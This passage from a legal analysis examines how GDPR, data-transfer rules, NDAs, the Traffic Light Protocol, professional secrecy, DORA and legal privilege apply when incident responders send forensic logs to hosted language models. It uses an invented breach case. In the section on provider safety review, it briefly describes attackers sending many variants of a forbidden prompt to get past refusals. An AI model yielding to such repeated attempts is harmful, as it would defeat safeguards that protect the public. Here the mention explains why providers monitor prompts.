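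The GDPR also imposes its own duties. Article 32 requires appropriate security, and Article 33 generally gives a controller 72 hours from learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notification should describe the breach and, where possible, give the approximate number of people affected, which investigators have to work out from the evidence. Cormack thought these duties too narrow to justify the whole investigation. A breach notification comes after detection, and the duty to notify does not cover near misses or later warnings to other organisations. Cormack also warned that teams working under different legal bases might hesitate to share data, because each basis has its own safeguards.

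Relying on a legal obligation has a practical advantage over relying on legitimate interests, because people have no right to object to the processing. If processing is based on legitimate interests, people may object, and the controller must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims. An active intrusion should amount to compelling grounds, but handling an objection still takes time.

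However, neither NIS2 nor the GDPR requires an organisation to use a hosted language model. Processing under Article 6(1)(c) must also be necessary, so the earlier argument about self-run models applies here too. The IAPP adds that the use of AI to detect and prevent attacks should comply with data protection law, so organisations cannot treat NIS2 as an exemption. The engineering firm would do best to cite the legal duty for work that the law clearly requires, such as establishing how many customers the breach affects, and legitimate interests for the rest.

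### Purpose, minimisation and security

Article 5(1)(b) limits the use of personal data to the purposes for which the controller collected it and to compatible ones. Security logs are kept to trace intruders, so using them for that fits their original purpose. The customer addresses came from sales, but checking which of them an intruder copied is closely connected with the duty to protect them, so that use is probably compatible too. Iavich and Iashvili cite reusing security logs to monitor staff for the human resources department as an example of a breach of the principle. A response firm that kept its client's prompts to improve its own detection product would also be using them for a new purpose.

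Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. This is a legal duty, and it applies to each prompt even after the controller has justified the investigation. The simplest way to apply it is to start from the question, as here for the invented case:

| Question | What the model needs | What it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Which account did the intruder use first? | The 200 selected events, with account names coded | Real names, customer addresses and all 14 credentials |
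| What does the malicious script do? | The script, once someone has decoded its outer layers and searched it for personal data | Any log events |
| Which of the 300 customers should the firm warn? | Nothing: a search on the firm's own systems can match the addresses | The addresses |
| Could the intruder have reached the payroll server? | The relevant part of the map, with hosts renamed | Names of administrators and device owners |

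Iavich and Iashvili's experiment offers some evidence that analysts need fewer details than they think, although analysts often object that they cannot know in advance which ones will matter. The SOC in the experiment cut the share of available attributes that it logged from 47% to 22%, and detection accuracy stayed the same. Fewer than 4% of analysts' queries concerned data more than 84 days old. However, the attacks were scripted, and reconstructing an unfamiliar intrusion may depend on an attribute that no detection rule uses. An investigator can keep the full log inside the organisation, send the model a narrow extract, and add to it if the model's answer shows that something is missing.

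Article 5 also requires personal data to be accurate. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* points out that a false statement generated by a model can still be personal data if it refers to an identifiable person. If the model names the wrong employee as the owner of the compromised account and the analyst copies this into the report, the firm has recorded a false statement about that employee. Someone should check the model's answer against the original events before it reaches a manager.

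Article 32 gives the controller a reason to investigate quickly, because the UK's Information Commissioner, as Cormack notes, has listed containment and recovery among the security measures that the law may require. The article also applies to the prompt itself, and it lists pseudonymisation and encryption as possible measures. It also affects evidence that is not personal data, such as a backup program's key. Sending the key to a provider would be hard to defend as appropriate security, because it puts at risk any customer records the key opens.

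### Telling people, and the limits on monitoring staff

Articles 13 and 14 require a controller to tell people why it uses their data, on what lawful basis, and who receives it, at least by category. Processors count as recipients. A notice that mentions "IT service providers" may cover the provider of a hosted model, but staff would learn more from a sentence explaining that the company and its contractors may use outside AI services to investigate security incidents. The privacy notice customers receive when they place an order should include a similar sentence.

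The timing of notice matters because an investigator may not want to alert a suspect. Article 14, which covers data obtained from other sources, makes an exception when notice would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. Article 13, which generally covers data that an employer gathers by observing its own staff, has no equivalent exception. An employer can avoid this problem by issuing a general notice before any incident. For unknown people behind outside IP addresses, the controller can usually rely on Article 14's exception for notice that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

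Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states set more specific rules for employment, so an analysis that is lawful in one country may need an extra step in another. In Germany, for example, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a say in whether and how an employer introduces technical systems that can monitor staff. The European Court of Human Rights has also set limits on monitoring employees. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), it asked whether an employer had told an employee in advance that it might monitor his messages, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

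An investigation of a compromised account can easily become an investigation of its owner. Cormack's answer is functional separation, which means using the data only for security and handling breaches of workplace rules in a different process. The balance of interests differs between the two, and only a security team can work with coded names. The analyst in the invented case may therefore ask the model which account behaved unusually. If the answer points to an employee who was browsing job advertisements at 02:14, the analyst should not pursue or share that detail. If it points to an employee who may have let the intruder in, the firm should open a separate inquiry with its own lawful basis before anyone asks the model about that person.

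### Guidance and decisions in 2025 and 2026

No European data protection authority appears to have published a decision in 2025 or 2026 about using a language model on forensic evidence, so investigators have to reason from guidance on other subjects.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July consultation draft, are about companies that collect data from the internet to train models. They apply the same three-step test and list filtering and pseudonymisation as ways to minimise data, so they support those measures but don't establish anything about logs. The guidelines on pseudonymisation, which the EDPB's annual report (2026) includes among the highlights of 2025, are closer to an investigator's daily work.

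Enforcement of the legitimate-interests test in other fields is more instructive. Mondaq's *Understanding legitimate interests under the GDPR* describes a digest of cross-border decisions by national regulators, which the EDPB published in March 2026 and which includes both good and bad examples. According to PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest*, most of the controllers in it failed at the balancing step, and some had not done an assessment before they began. Controllers whose practices lead to a formal decision probably comply less well than average, so the digest does not show that the test is usually impossible to pass. It does suggest that an assessment written after a complaint will not persuade a regulator.

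It is less clear how closely a regulator will examine a careful assessment. Wery argues that authorities should not replace a controller's judgement with their own if the controller acted reasonably, but thinks the final guidelines leave unresolved how far they have the power to do so. Because there is no decision on forensic use to guide controllers, a controller's best protection is a dated record of why it thought the hosted model was necessary and what it removed from the prompt.

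### Impact assessments, and what to prepare before an incident

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, particularly if it uses new technology. Guidelines that the EU's regulators adopted in 2017 list nine criteria for high risk and advise that meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. A SOC that regularly sends staff logs to a hosted model meets at least two. The technology is new, and employees count as vulnerable because they cannot easily refuse. The processing may also amount to systematic monitoring on a large scale. One short extract with coded names might not need an assessment, but the controller would have to decide that for each extract. Writing one assessment that covers all incidents is less work, and Article 35 allows this for a set of similar operations.

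The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the controller must consult the regulator. The regulator has up to eight weeks to reply and can add six more, which is too long to wait during an incident.

A controller can write most of this in advance because its reasons for investigating change little from one intrusion to the next. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, has published a template for describing incident response as a processing activity, including which of a team's services may involve personal data. The EDPB has decided to develop a template for legitimate-interest assessments, according to an announcement that Europrivacy reproduced in February 2026. A controller can also settle the staff and customer notices,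 any works council consultation, and the provider contract before it needs them.

During the incident, the analyst then has to add only a short note, which should identify the incident, the question for the model and the data in the prompt, and explain why the organisation's existing internal tools are inadequate. The last point is much easier to establish in a rehearsal. The organisation can put the same questions about made-up logs to a hosted model and a self-run one, and compare the answers and the time each took. It will then know before a real intrusion which tasks justify sending evidence outside the organisation.

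## Checking the provider's legal role and transfers outside Europe

Even with a good reason to use a hosted model, the engineering firm in the invented case can break the GDPR by losing track of who handles its data. It has a contract with the response firm, the response firm has an account with a model provider, and the provider buys computing and support from other companies. Article 28 of the GDPR governs each of these relationships. Chapter V adds conditions when personal data leaves the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

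### What Article 28 requires at each link

The engineering firm is the controller and the response firm is its processor. A model provider that the response firm brings in is a sub-processor, meaning a processor that works for another processor. The provider's own suppliers are sub-processors too if they handle the evidence.

A controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection, and a written contract must bind each one. The contract must limit the processor to the controller's documented instructions, require security and confidentiality, allow audits, and require the processor to delete or return the data when the work ends. The response firm must impose the same data protection obligations on the model provider, and it remains liable to the engineering firm if the provider fails to meet them.

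The response firm also needs the engineering firm's written authorisation before it engages the provider. A specific authorisation names the provider. Under a general authorisation, the response firm may add sub-processors but must first tell the engineering firm about each one so that it can object.

According to the EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), the final decision on every sub-processor remains with the controller, who should have each one's name, address and contact person readily available, regardless of risk. Riskier processing requires closer checks, but the controller need not routinely ask for copies of sub-processing contracts.

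Few customers are large enough to negotiate with a model provider, so most accept its standard terms. The table compares Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* with OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since January 2026.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Processes data only to provide or maintain the service and as the customer instructs, unless applicable law requires otherwise | Processes data only as the customer instructs, which includes the customer's settings, unless applicable law requires otherwise |
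| New sub-processors | Customer has 15 days to object, after which silence counts as consent | Customer has 30 days to object; either side may end the affected service if they cannot agree |
| Security breach | Notice within 48 hours | Notice without undue delay |
| Audit | Usually once in 12 months, normally at the customer's expense | At most once a year, at the customer's expense; a summary of audit reports may replace it where the law allows |
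| End of contract | Deletes within 30 days, except for legal duties, disputes and data needed "to combat harmful use" | Returns or deletes on instruction, except where the law requires storage |

Each objection period starts when the provider notifies its customer, which in the invented case is the response firm. If the response firm takes ten days to forward a notice from Anthropic, the engineering firm has five days left to object.

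Anthropic's addendum also describes the customer as the controller, although the response firm is only a processor. This may not be a problem, because under the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), roles depend on what each party actually does, and contract terms are not always decisive. The addendum also includes transfer clauses for customers that are processors themselves. The response firm should still record that it is acting for a client.

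Neither addendum is written for sensitive evidence. Anthropic's lists "None" under special categories of data. OpenAI's schedule covers sensitive data only if a user includes it unexpectedly, which does not fit an investigator who uploads a web log knowing that it may reveal illnesses.

### A model the client never authorised

The rule on prior authorisation is probably the easiest to break during an incident. Suppose the engineering firm signed its contract with the response firm two years ago, and the annex lists a cloud host and a ticketing service but no model provider. An analyst who pastes the 200 login events into a hosted model at three in the morning could break the rule, even if the response firm has a business account with suitable terms, the provider does not train on the data, and the model's answer is correct.

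The response firm has still breached Article 28, because its client never authorised the provider. It has probably also broken its promise to the provider, since OpenAI's customers guarantee that they have all the authorisations needed to supply the data. If a regulator asks the engineering firm who received the staff data, the firm's answer will be wrong.

The response firm could also become a controller under Article 28(10), which treats a processor as a controller for any processing whose purposes and means it decides itself. The firm would then need its own lawful basis for that processing. Using an unapproved tool for the client's investigation may not make the firm a controller, because the purpose is still the client's, but keeping the answers to build a product would.

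A response firm can end up using a new model without choosing it, because the maker of a tool it already uses may add one. BRYTER's *Addendum Claude* shows how a software supplier can handle such an addition. It makes Anthropic a sub-processor only when the feature is activated, limits Anthropic's role to computing answers, and covers processing outside the EU in a separate clause. The models run through Microsoft Foundry, a cloud platform, and customers have reason to question the addendum's claim that Microsoft does not process the content of prompts because it only provides the infrastructure. Under the GDPR, carrying or storing a prompt is processing even if nobody reads it.

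Authorisation is quick to obtain if someone at the client can give it. An e-mail like this is enough: "You may send coded log extracts from this incident to [provider], through [platform], for processing in [country]. You may not send credentials or the network map." It is better to agree on this when signing the contract, because during an incident the client's e-mail may be down or controlled by the intruder.

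### Whether a provider that reviews prompts is still a processor

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe themselves as processors for their business customers. Anthropic adds in its help pages that it processes these customers' data only as they instruct. But providers also check prompts for misuse, and it is doubtful that they do this purely on their customers' behalf.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores prompts sent to its most capable models because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, someone might send hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may be just as hard to recognise from a single message. Automated systems therefore examine the stored prompts, and a small group of approved reviewers can read the ones they flag. According to Anthropic's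 *Covered Models*, the policy applies on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds, though some customers can get temporary exemptions from storage.

The argument for calling the provider a processor starts with the contract. By signing Anthropic's addendum, the customer agrees that the processing includes maintaining the "quality, security, and integrity" of the service. Under the EDPB's guidelines on roles, a processor may decide practical details and have some discretion over how best to serve the controller. Article 32 also requires processors to keep data secure. A cloud host does not normally become a controller by scanning for malware. Monitoring can also benefit the customer, for example when the provider notices strange requests made with a stolen access key.

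The opposing case depends on who decides why the review happens. An incident response firm wants to know which account an intruder used, and has not asked anyone to check its own analysts for criminal activity. The provider decides to look for misuse and chooses what to flag, who may read it, and how long to store it. A customer who disagrees usually has to use a different model. Anthropic describes the storage as support for "our safety work". The review and storage mostly benefit the provider and possible victims elsewhere, rather than the customer.

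The deletion terms strengthen this case. Article 28 lets a processor keep data after the service ends only if EU or member-state law requires it. Anthropic's addendum also lets the company keep data it needs to combat harmful use, which is hard to reconcile with being only a processor. OpenAI's addendum has no such exception. It limits processing to delivering the service and does not mention reviewing prompts for misuse, so it is unclear whether such a review is part of the service.

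A company can be a processor for one operation and a controller for another. In 2019, after an investigation by the European Data Protection Supervisor, Microsoft agreed to be the controller for some operations in its cloud services, including combating cyberattacks on its products. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists providing commercial services among the situations in which Anthropic may be a controller, but the relevant excerpt does not specifically mention safety review.

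No court or regulator appears to have decided whether a language model provider that checks customers' prompts is a processor or a controller. Checking a prompt automatically while computing the answer fits the role of a processor fairly well. Storing prompts so that the provider can compare them over time and have its staff read some of them looks more like a controller's activity, and customers should plan for the provider to be a controller in that case. The provider could still be a controller if the stored copies were moved to the customer's own cloud, an option that Anthropic is introducing for some customers, because under the EDPB's guidelines a company can be a controller without having access to the data.

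If the provider is a controller for the review, several things change for the engineering firm:

- It is disclosing data to another controller, so it needs a lawful basis for the disclosure, and the provider needs one for the review. Health data and other special categories also need an exception under Article 9.
- It cannot rely on Article 28 to give the provider instructions about the review, audit it or demand deletion.
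- Its privacy notices should cover the disclosure, and the provider has its own duty to inform people unless an exception applies.
- The response firm cannot agree to the review on its own authority, because the evidence belongs to its client's processing.

Replacing names with codes helps here because, under *EDPS v SRB*, a provider with no realistic means of identifying anyone in an extract does not hold personal data, and so cannot be a controller of it. The firm should also ask the provider in writing which role it claims for safety review, and keep the reply.

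### When an API call is a transfer

The GDPR does not define a transfer, but EDPB guidelines finalised in 2023 set three conditions: the GDPR applies to the sender's processing, the sender discloses the data or makes it available to another controller or processor, and the recipient is in a country outside the EEA. An API call from the response firm's office in the EU to a company in the United States meets all three. Encrypting the connection makes no difference, because the recipient decrypts the prompt.

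The call may instead go to a European subsidiary. OpenAI's customers in the EEA contract with OpenAI Ireland, so their first disclosure stays within the EU. A transfer occurs when OpenAI Ireland passes the data to an affiliate or supplier outside the EEA. The engineering firm remains responsible even though it is two contracts away. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion, the processor that exports the data should prepare the documents justifying the transfer, and the controller should assess them and be able to show them to a regulator.

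Remote access can also be a transfer. If the prompt is on a server in Frankfurt and an engineer at the American parent company opens it from Seattle, the subsidiary has made it available outside the EEA. An employee of the response firm who reads the same prompt on a business trip outside the EEA does not cause a transfer, because the employee is not a separate controller or processor. The firm must still keep the data secure.

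### The Data Privacy Framework and the *Latombe* case

A transfer is simplest if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. Its 2023 decision on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework covers only American companies that have joined the scheme and promised to follow its rules. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 3,700 organisations took part in November 2026. Before relying on the framework, a customer should check the public list for the exact company that receives the data.

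The Court of Justice of the EU struck down the framework's two predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because of American surveillance, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts. To meet the Court's objections, the United States limited its intelligence agencies by executive order and created the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the executive branch that hears complaints from Europeans.

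Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision. He also sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The General Court dismissed the action (case T-553/23) on 3 September 2025. It found the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges adequate. It also held that intelligence agencies don't need independent approval before collecting data in bulk, provided that judges can review the collection afterwards.

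Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. The first two concern whether the review court is independent and whether an executive order can establish a proper tribunal. The third challenges the ruling on bulk collection, and the fourth concerns the US president's power to secretly update the permitted purposes of such collection. Duball reports that the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

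Nash (2025) warned in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* that the framework was vulnerable to political change in Washington. Within eight months, a US Supreme Court ruling gave this warning some support. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces the promises companies make under the framework, and the European Commission's adequacy decision relies on the FTC's independence.

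The privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems successfully challenged both earlier schemes, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) that the framework has lost its foundation because the EU's treaties require independent oversight. In the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, EDPB chair Talus (2026) asked the Commission to assess the ruling's effect. Duball reports that officials from both sides told an IAPP conference in November that they saw no threat, because the FTC's powers are unchanged and complaints go through several other steps before reaching it. Propp and Swire (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism*, reject the wider claim that the ruling also defeats the review court.

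The FTC can still act against a company that breaks its promises, as the officials say, but that does not answer noyb's legal point about whether the president can stop it from acting. *Slaughter* may play little part in Latombe's appeal, because EU courts normally judge an action for annulment on the facts and law at the date of the contested decision. Schrems's lawyers are preparing a separate challenge that relies on *Slaughter*. Companies can lawfully use the framework until the Court of Justice annuls the adequacy decision or the Commission withdraws it.

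### Standard contractual clauses and the transfer assessment

The main alternative is a set of standard contractual clauses, which the Commission adopted in 2021 and which the parties may not rewrite. The clauses come in four modules. Module Two covers transfers from a controller to a processor. The response firm needs Module Three, which covers transfers between processors. Anthropic's addendum incorporates both, but not Module One, which covers transfers between controllers. A provider that is a controller for its safety review would therefore need another legal ground for those transfers, such as membership of the framework.

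Signing the clauses is not enough, because a contract cannot bind the American government. Since its 2020 judgment in *Schrems II*, the Court of Justice has required exporters to check whether the law of the destination would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. For the 200 login events, the assessment would run as follows:

1. List each company that can receive or open the prompt, and the country from which it does so.
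2. Match each transfer to the framework, a module of the clauses or another ground in Chapter V.
3. Examine the laws under which authorities could demand the data. Anthropic promises to supply information for this on request.
4. Reduce what a demand could reveal, mainly by coding names and hosts and keeping the key in the EU.
5. Record the conclusion, and review it when the law changes or the Court decides Latombe's appeal.

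Encryption does little in the fourth step because a hosted model normally needs readable text. In its recommendations on transfers, the EDPB could find no effective technical protection for a cloud service that needs readable data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers.

Many companies sign the clauses in case a court strikes down the framework. The clauses offer good protection against a ruling based on the FTC, and a Commission official told the same conference that *Slaughter* does not affect them. They would help less if Latombe won on surveillance grounds. The limits on American intelligence agencies and the right to complain to the review court also support assessments under the clauses, so a judgment that found these safeguards inadequate would undermine both the framework and the clauses.

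### EU regions and the CLOUD Act

Cloud companies let customers choose a region, a group of data centres in a particular area. Choosing an EU region may determine only where the provider stores data. The model may still run elsewhere, and support staff or safety reviewers may have access from abroad. Anthropic, for example, says that stored prompts stay in Amazon's cloud when customers use Amazon Bedrock and in Google's cloud when they use Google's platform. From this, a customer can learn which company holds the prompts but not which country they are in.

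US authorities can also demand data stored in Europe. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, communications and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction must produce data within their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it, if the authorities have a warrant or another valid legal order. A provider may challenge the order. The Act covers a European subsidiary's data if the American parent controls that data, which depends on how the companies divide technical access and legal authority. In June 2025, a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee it would never hand over French data without France's agreement, but said this had never happened.

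Article 48 of the GDPR does not recognise a foreign order merely because a foreign court issued it. An international agreement can make the order enforceable. Without one, the provider needs both a lawful basis and a ground for transfer under Chapter V to comply. A provider may therefore have to choose which country's law to break. Both addenda allow processing that "applicable law" requires, without limiting this to European law. The EDPB warns in its opinion on processors that such a broad exception does not release a processor from the GDPR or turn a foreign demand into the controller's instruction. OpenAI promises to tell the customer about a binding demand from law enforcement if the law allows, and the standard clauses contain a similar duty.

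Processing entirely within the EU still has advantages. If a European company runs the model, stores the prompts and reviews them in the EU, and nobody elsewhere can open them, ordinary use involves no transfer. The engineering firm then needs no transfer clauses for that use and can ignore the outcome of Latombe's appeal. Fewer people can access the evidence, and European regulators can more easily inspect those who do. The EDPB considers that ordinary use involves no transfer even if the European company has a foreign parent, but that handing data to a foreign authority would be a transfer. The customer must therefore consider the risk that a foreign authority will demand the data when choosing the provider.

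Using a provider with no American parent or business largely removes the CLOUD Act problem. For the map of 60 hosts, this may matter more than Chapter V, which restricts only transfers of personal data. Most of the map isn't personal data, so under Chapter V the firm could send that part anywhere in the world.

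## Checking confidentiality duties to clients, partners and courts

The GDPR does not restrict most of the network map in the hypothetical case, but the response firm may still not be allowed to send it to a model provider. Contracts, sharing rules, professional law and court orders can protect information whether or not it identifies anybody. Few of them mention language models, so an investigator usually has to work out whether terms such as "disclose" and "third party" apply to sending a prompt to a provider.

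### Client contracts and court orders

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) usually treats almost everything a contractor learns on the job as confidential. It also lists who else may see this information, typically employees, professional advisers and approved subcontractors who need it and have accepted similar duties. The investigator should check whether the model provider is a permitted recipient and has accepted the duties the agreement requires. A client's authorisation under Article 28 of the GDPR is not enough, because it covers only personal data.

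US judges have begun to address the argument that a prompt discloses nothing if only a machine reads it. The argument has come up in disputes over protective orders, which limit what the parties to a lawsuit may do with each other's documents. *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026) reports that at least five federal district courts had issued or analysed limits on generative AI in such orders by early 2026.

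One of these disputes concerned an order that did not mention AI. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a ruling in a Colorado employment case, Dominguez Braswell (2026) observed that the order prohibited disclosure in any fashion, not only to a person, and that sending documents to an AI provider that stores them "may violate" such an order. The remark is tentative and appears in a footnote, but many NDAs are worded as broadly as this order.

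The judge then added a clause on AI, which would also serve as a test for an NDA. It allows a party to put confidential information into an AI tool only if:

- the provider's contract forbids it to use the input to train or improve its model
- the contract forbids it to pass the input on, except where this is essential to the service and the recipient accepts equal duties
- the contract lets the user delete the information on request
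- the user keeps written proof of these terms

The judge expected the clause to rule out most free and cheap tools. Some business contracts may not satisfy it either. For example, Anthropic's exception for data needed to combat harmful use is hard to reconcile with deletion on request.

Agents raise another problem because they can open files that nobody has deliberately uploaded. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case against Airbnb, kept the company's confidential files on his own drive and gave OpenAI's Codex agent access to the folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge rejected this argument on 2 December and held that he had submitted the files to the tool. The judge ruled against him even though he said his account had been at Business level or above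 throughout. Tillman also admitted that he could not certify what happened in the provider's storage and backup systems. A response firm that promises in an NDA to destroy every copy has the same difficulty.

A court can restrict the use of AI tools on documents that nobody has marked confidential. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc* (March 2026), a case about pollution from a chemical plant, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas barred both sides from putting any document received from the other into "open" AI tools, which learn from what users submit, but allowed "closed" ones. It accepted that data might be impossible to recover from an open tool, and that documents from critical infrastructure could help criminals. The second concern applies directly to network maps. The court's reasoning on the GDPR is weaker, because it overlooked the lawful bases other than consent.

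### Shared threat intelligence

Response teams label the warnings they send each other about attacks to control how far the warnings spread. The usual labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by a working group of the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). Version 2.0 replaced the earlier version in August 2022, according to the encyclopaedia article *System for classifying sensitive information*.

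The protocol has no rule for model providers, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Label | Who may receive the information | May it go to a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | No |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | No, unless the source agrees |
| TLP:AMBER | As above, plus the organisation's clients who need it | No, unless the source agrees: the provider is a supplier, not a client |
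| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Doubtful: ask the source, and never use a consumer account |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Yes |

Each item needs a check of whether its label allows sharing it with the provider and, if not, whether the source has given permission. Version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* required explicit permission for sharing beyond what the label allows, and version 2.0 keeps that rule.

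Read very strictly, TLP:AMBER+STRICT would prevent a team from keeping a warning in a cloud-hosted mailbox, which plenty of teams do. Sources probably tolerate ordinary e-mail hosting, but they may not accept a company whose staff may read flagged prompts. A sharing group can avoid the argument by agreeing on a standing rule for models. The protocol is not law, although a membership agreement can make it binding. The usual penalty for ignoring a label is the loss of trust that Cormack described.

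Labels also get lost. If a search tool returns the address of a control server without the source report's label, neither the analyst nor the agent can tell that the address is restricted. The tool's developers should make it return the label too, or exclude restricted reports from the search.

### Unpatched flaws and trade secrets

People who find a flaw in a product often tell its maker privately and agree to publish nothing until a patch is ready or a deadline passes, commonly after about 90 days. Others who need to prepare may learn the details early if they accept the same embargo. An investigator who has such details should check whether the people who set the embargo allow the model's provider to receive them before publication. The provider usually has no part in fixing the flaw, so the answer will be no unless someone has asked for permission. An analyst can still ask a hosted model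 about the general class of flaw without naming the product or including the attack code.

Trade-secret law works differently, because a careless disclosure can end the protection. Under a 2016 EU directive, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law has a similar test. The engineering firm's unpublished designs may qualify, and an archive that the intruder prepared for theft may contain them.

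The investigator should ask whether the owner of a secret could convince a judge that sending it to this provider, on these terms, was consistent with reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies routinely share secrets with contractors under confidentiality agreements, and a business contract that forbids training and disclosure should count in the same way. A consumer account whose terms permit training would be hard to defend. The risk falls mainly on the client, since an analyst at the response firm could weaken the client's legal protection.

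### Professional secrecy and financial firms

Some clients are bound by professional secrecy laws. In Germany, section 203 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence for doctors, lawyers and several other professionals to reveal what people have confided to them. They may let outside contractors see these secrets as far as the work requires, but they must bind the contractors to secrecy, and contractors who reveal the secrets can commit the offence too. If a German lawyer uses a service provided abroad, the other country must normally protect the secrets to a comparable standard. A response firm working for a hospital or law office should ask the client whether its professional law allows the model provider to assist the firm, and whether the provider has promised secrecy in the required form.

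A provider can change its terms after the client has approved them. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) warns American lawyers that Anthropic's move to store prompts sent to its most capable models affects privileged work. Lutkus, an attorney who has directed responses to several hundred incidents, calls such quiet updates "a compliance event".

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Article 30 lists what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain, including where the supplier processes data, how it protects the data's confidentiality, the return of data when the contract ends, and help during incidents. Contracts for services that support a critical or important function must also include terms such as an exit plan and unrestricted rights of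 access, inspection and audit. The large model providers' standard audit terms are poorly suited to these rights.

The question for a financial client is whether its DORA register lists the model service and whether the contracts behind that service contain the Article 30 terms. The contracts matter because a response firm that uses a hosted model brings in a subcontractor. DORA covers the whole service, so removing names from a log does not take the provider out of its scope. A bank that wants to use a hosted model for investigations has to arrange it well before an intrusion.

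### Why lawyers direct investigations

After a breach, a company can expect lawsuits and questions from regulators, but the most useful report on the breach lists the company's own mistakes. Many companies therefore have an outside lawyer hire the response firm, hoping that legal privilege will keep the report from opponents.

In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Since *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which involved an accountant helping a law firm advise its client, the privilege can also cover an expert who assists the lawyer. The work-product doctrine separately protects material that a party or its representatives prepare for expected litigation. This protection is less absolute than privilege, because an opponent who badly needs the material can sometimes obtain it, but it is harder to lose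 by showing the material to someone else.

Hiring investigators through a lawyer does not by itself make their report privileged. After the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, and the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Privilege also does not protect the underlying facts. The fact that someone logged in at 02:14 is open to discovery, although a consultant's explanation of the login for the lawyer may be protected.

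Privilege rules differ in other countries. In English law, a consultant's report usually qualifies for privilege only if litigation was its dominant purpose, and EU competition investigators do not recognise privilege for in-house lawyers. *Watch out for AI’s potential impact on legal privilege* (Jacklin-Levin, 2026) reports that disputes over AI and privilege have also reached courts in South Africa and the UK. The rulings most directly relevant to hosted models are American, and they matter to a European firm that American customers might sue.

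### *Heppner* and the rulings that followed

Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that the government could read them.

The judge refused attorney-client privilege for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the exchanges were not confidential, because Heppner had accepted a privacy policy that allowed Anthropic to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Third, Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude. His purpose when he typed was what counted, so giving the results to his lawyers later made no difference. The judge also refused work-product protection, because the lawyers had not requested the documents and the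 documents did not reveal the lawyers' strategy.

Footnote 3 matters most to an investigator. Heppner had typed in some information from his lawyers. Rakoff wrote that even if this information was privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by sharing it with any other third party. An analyst who pastes a lawyer's memo into a consumer chatbot could therefore lose protection for both the memo and the chatbot's answer.

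Other judges have been more lenient about work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in Michigan on 10 February, the court refused to order disclosure from a plaintiff who had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare the case. eDiscovery Today's *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI* (2026) quotes the court as saying that AI programs "are tools, not persons", and that a waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. Dominguez Braswell agreed in *Morgan*, and distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case about a man who had lawyers and acted without them. Gil's analysis in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (2026), reports that a Texas court also accepted a claim of privilege for a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute.

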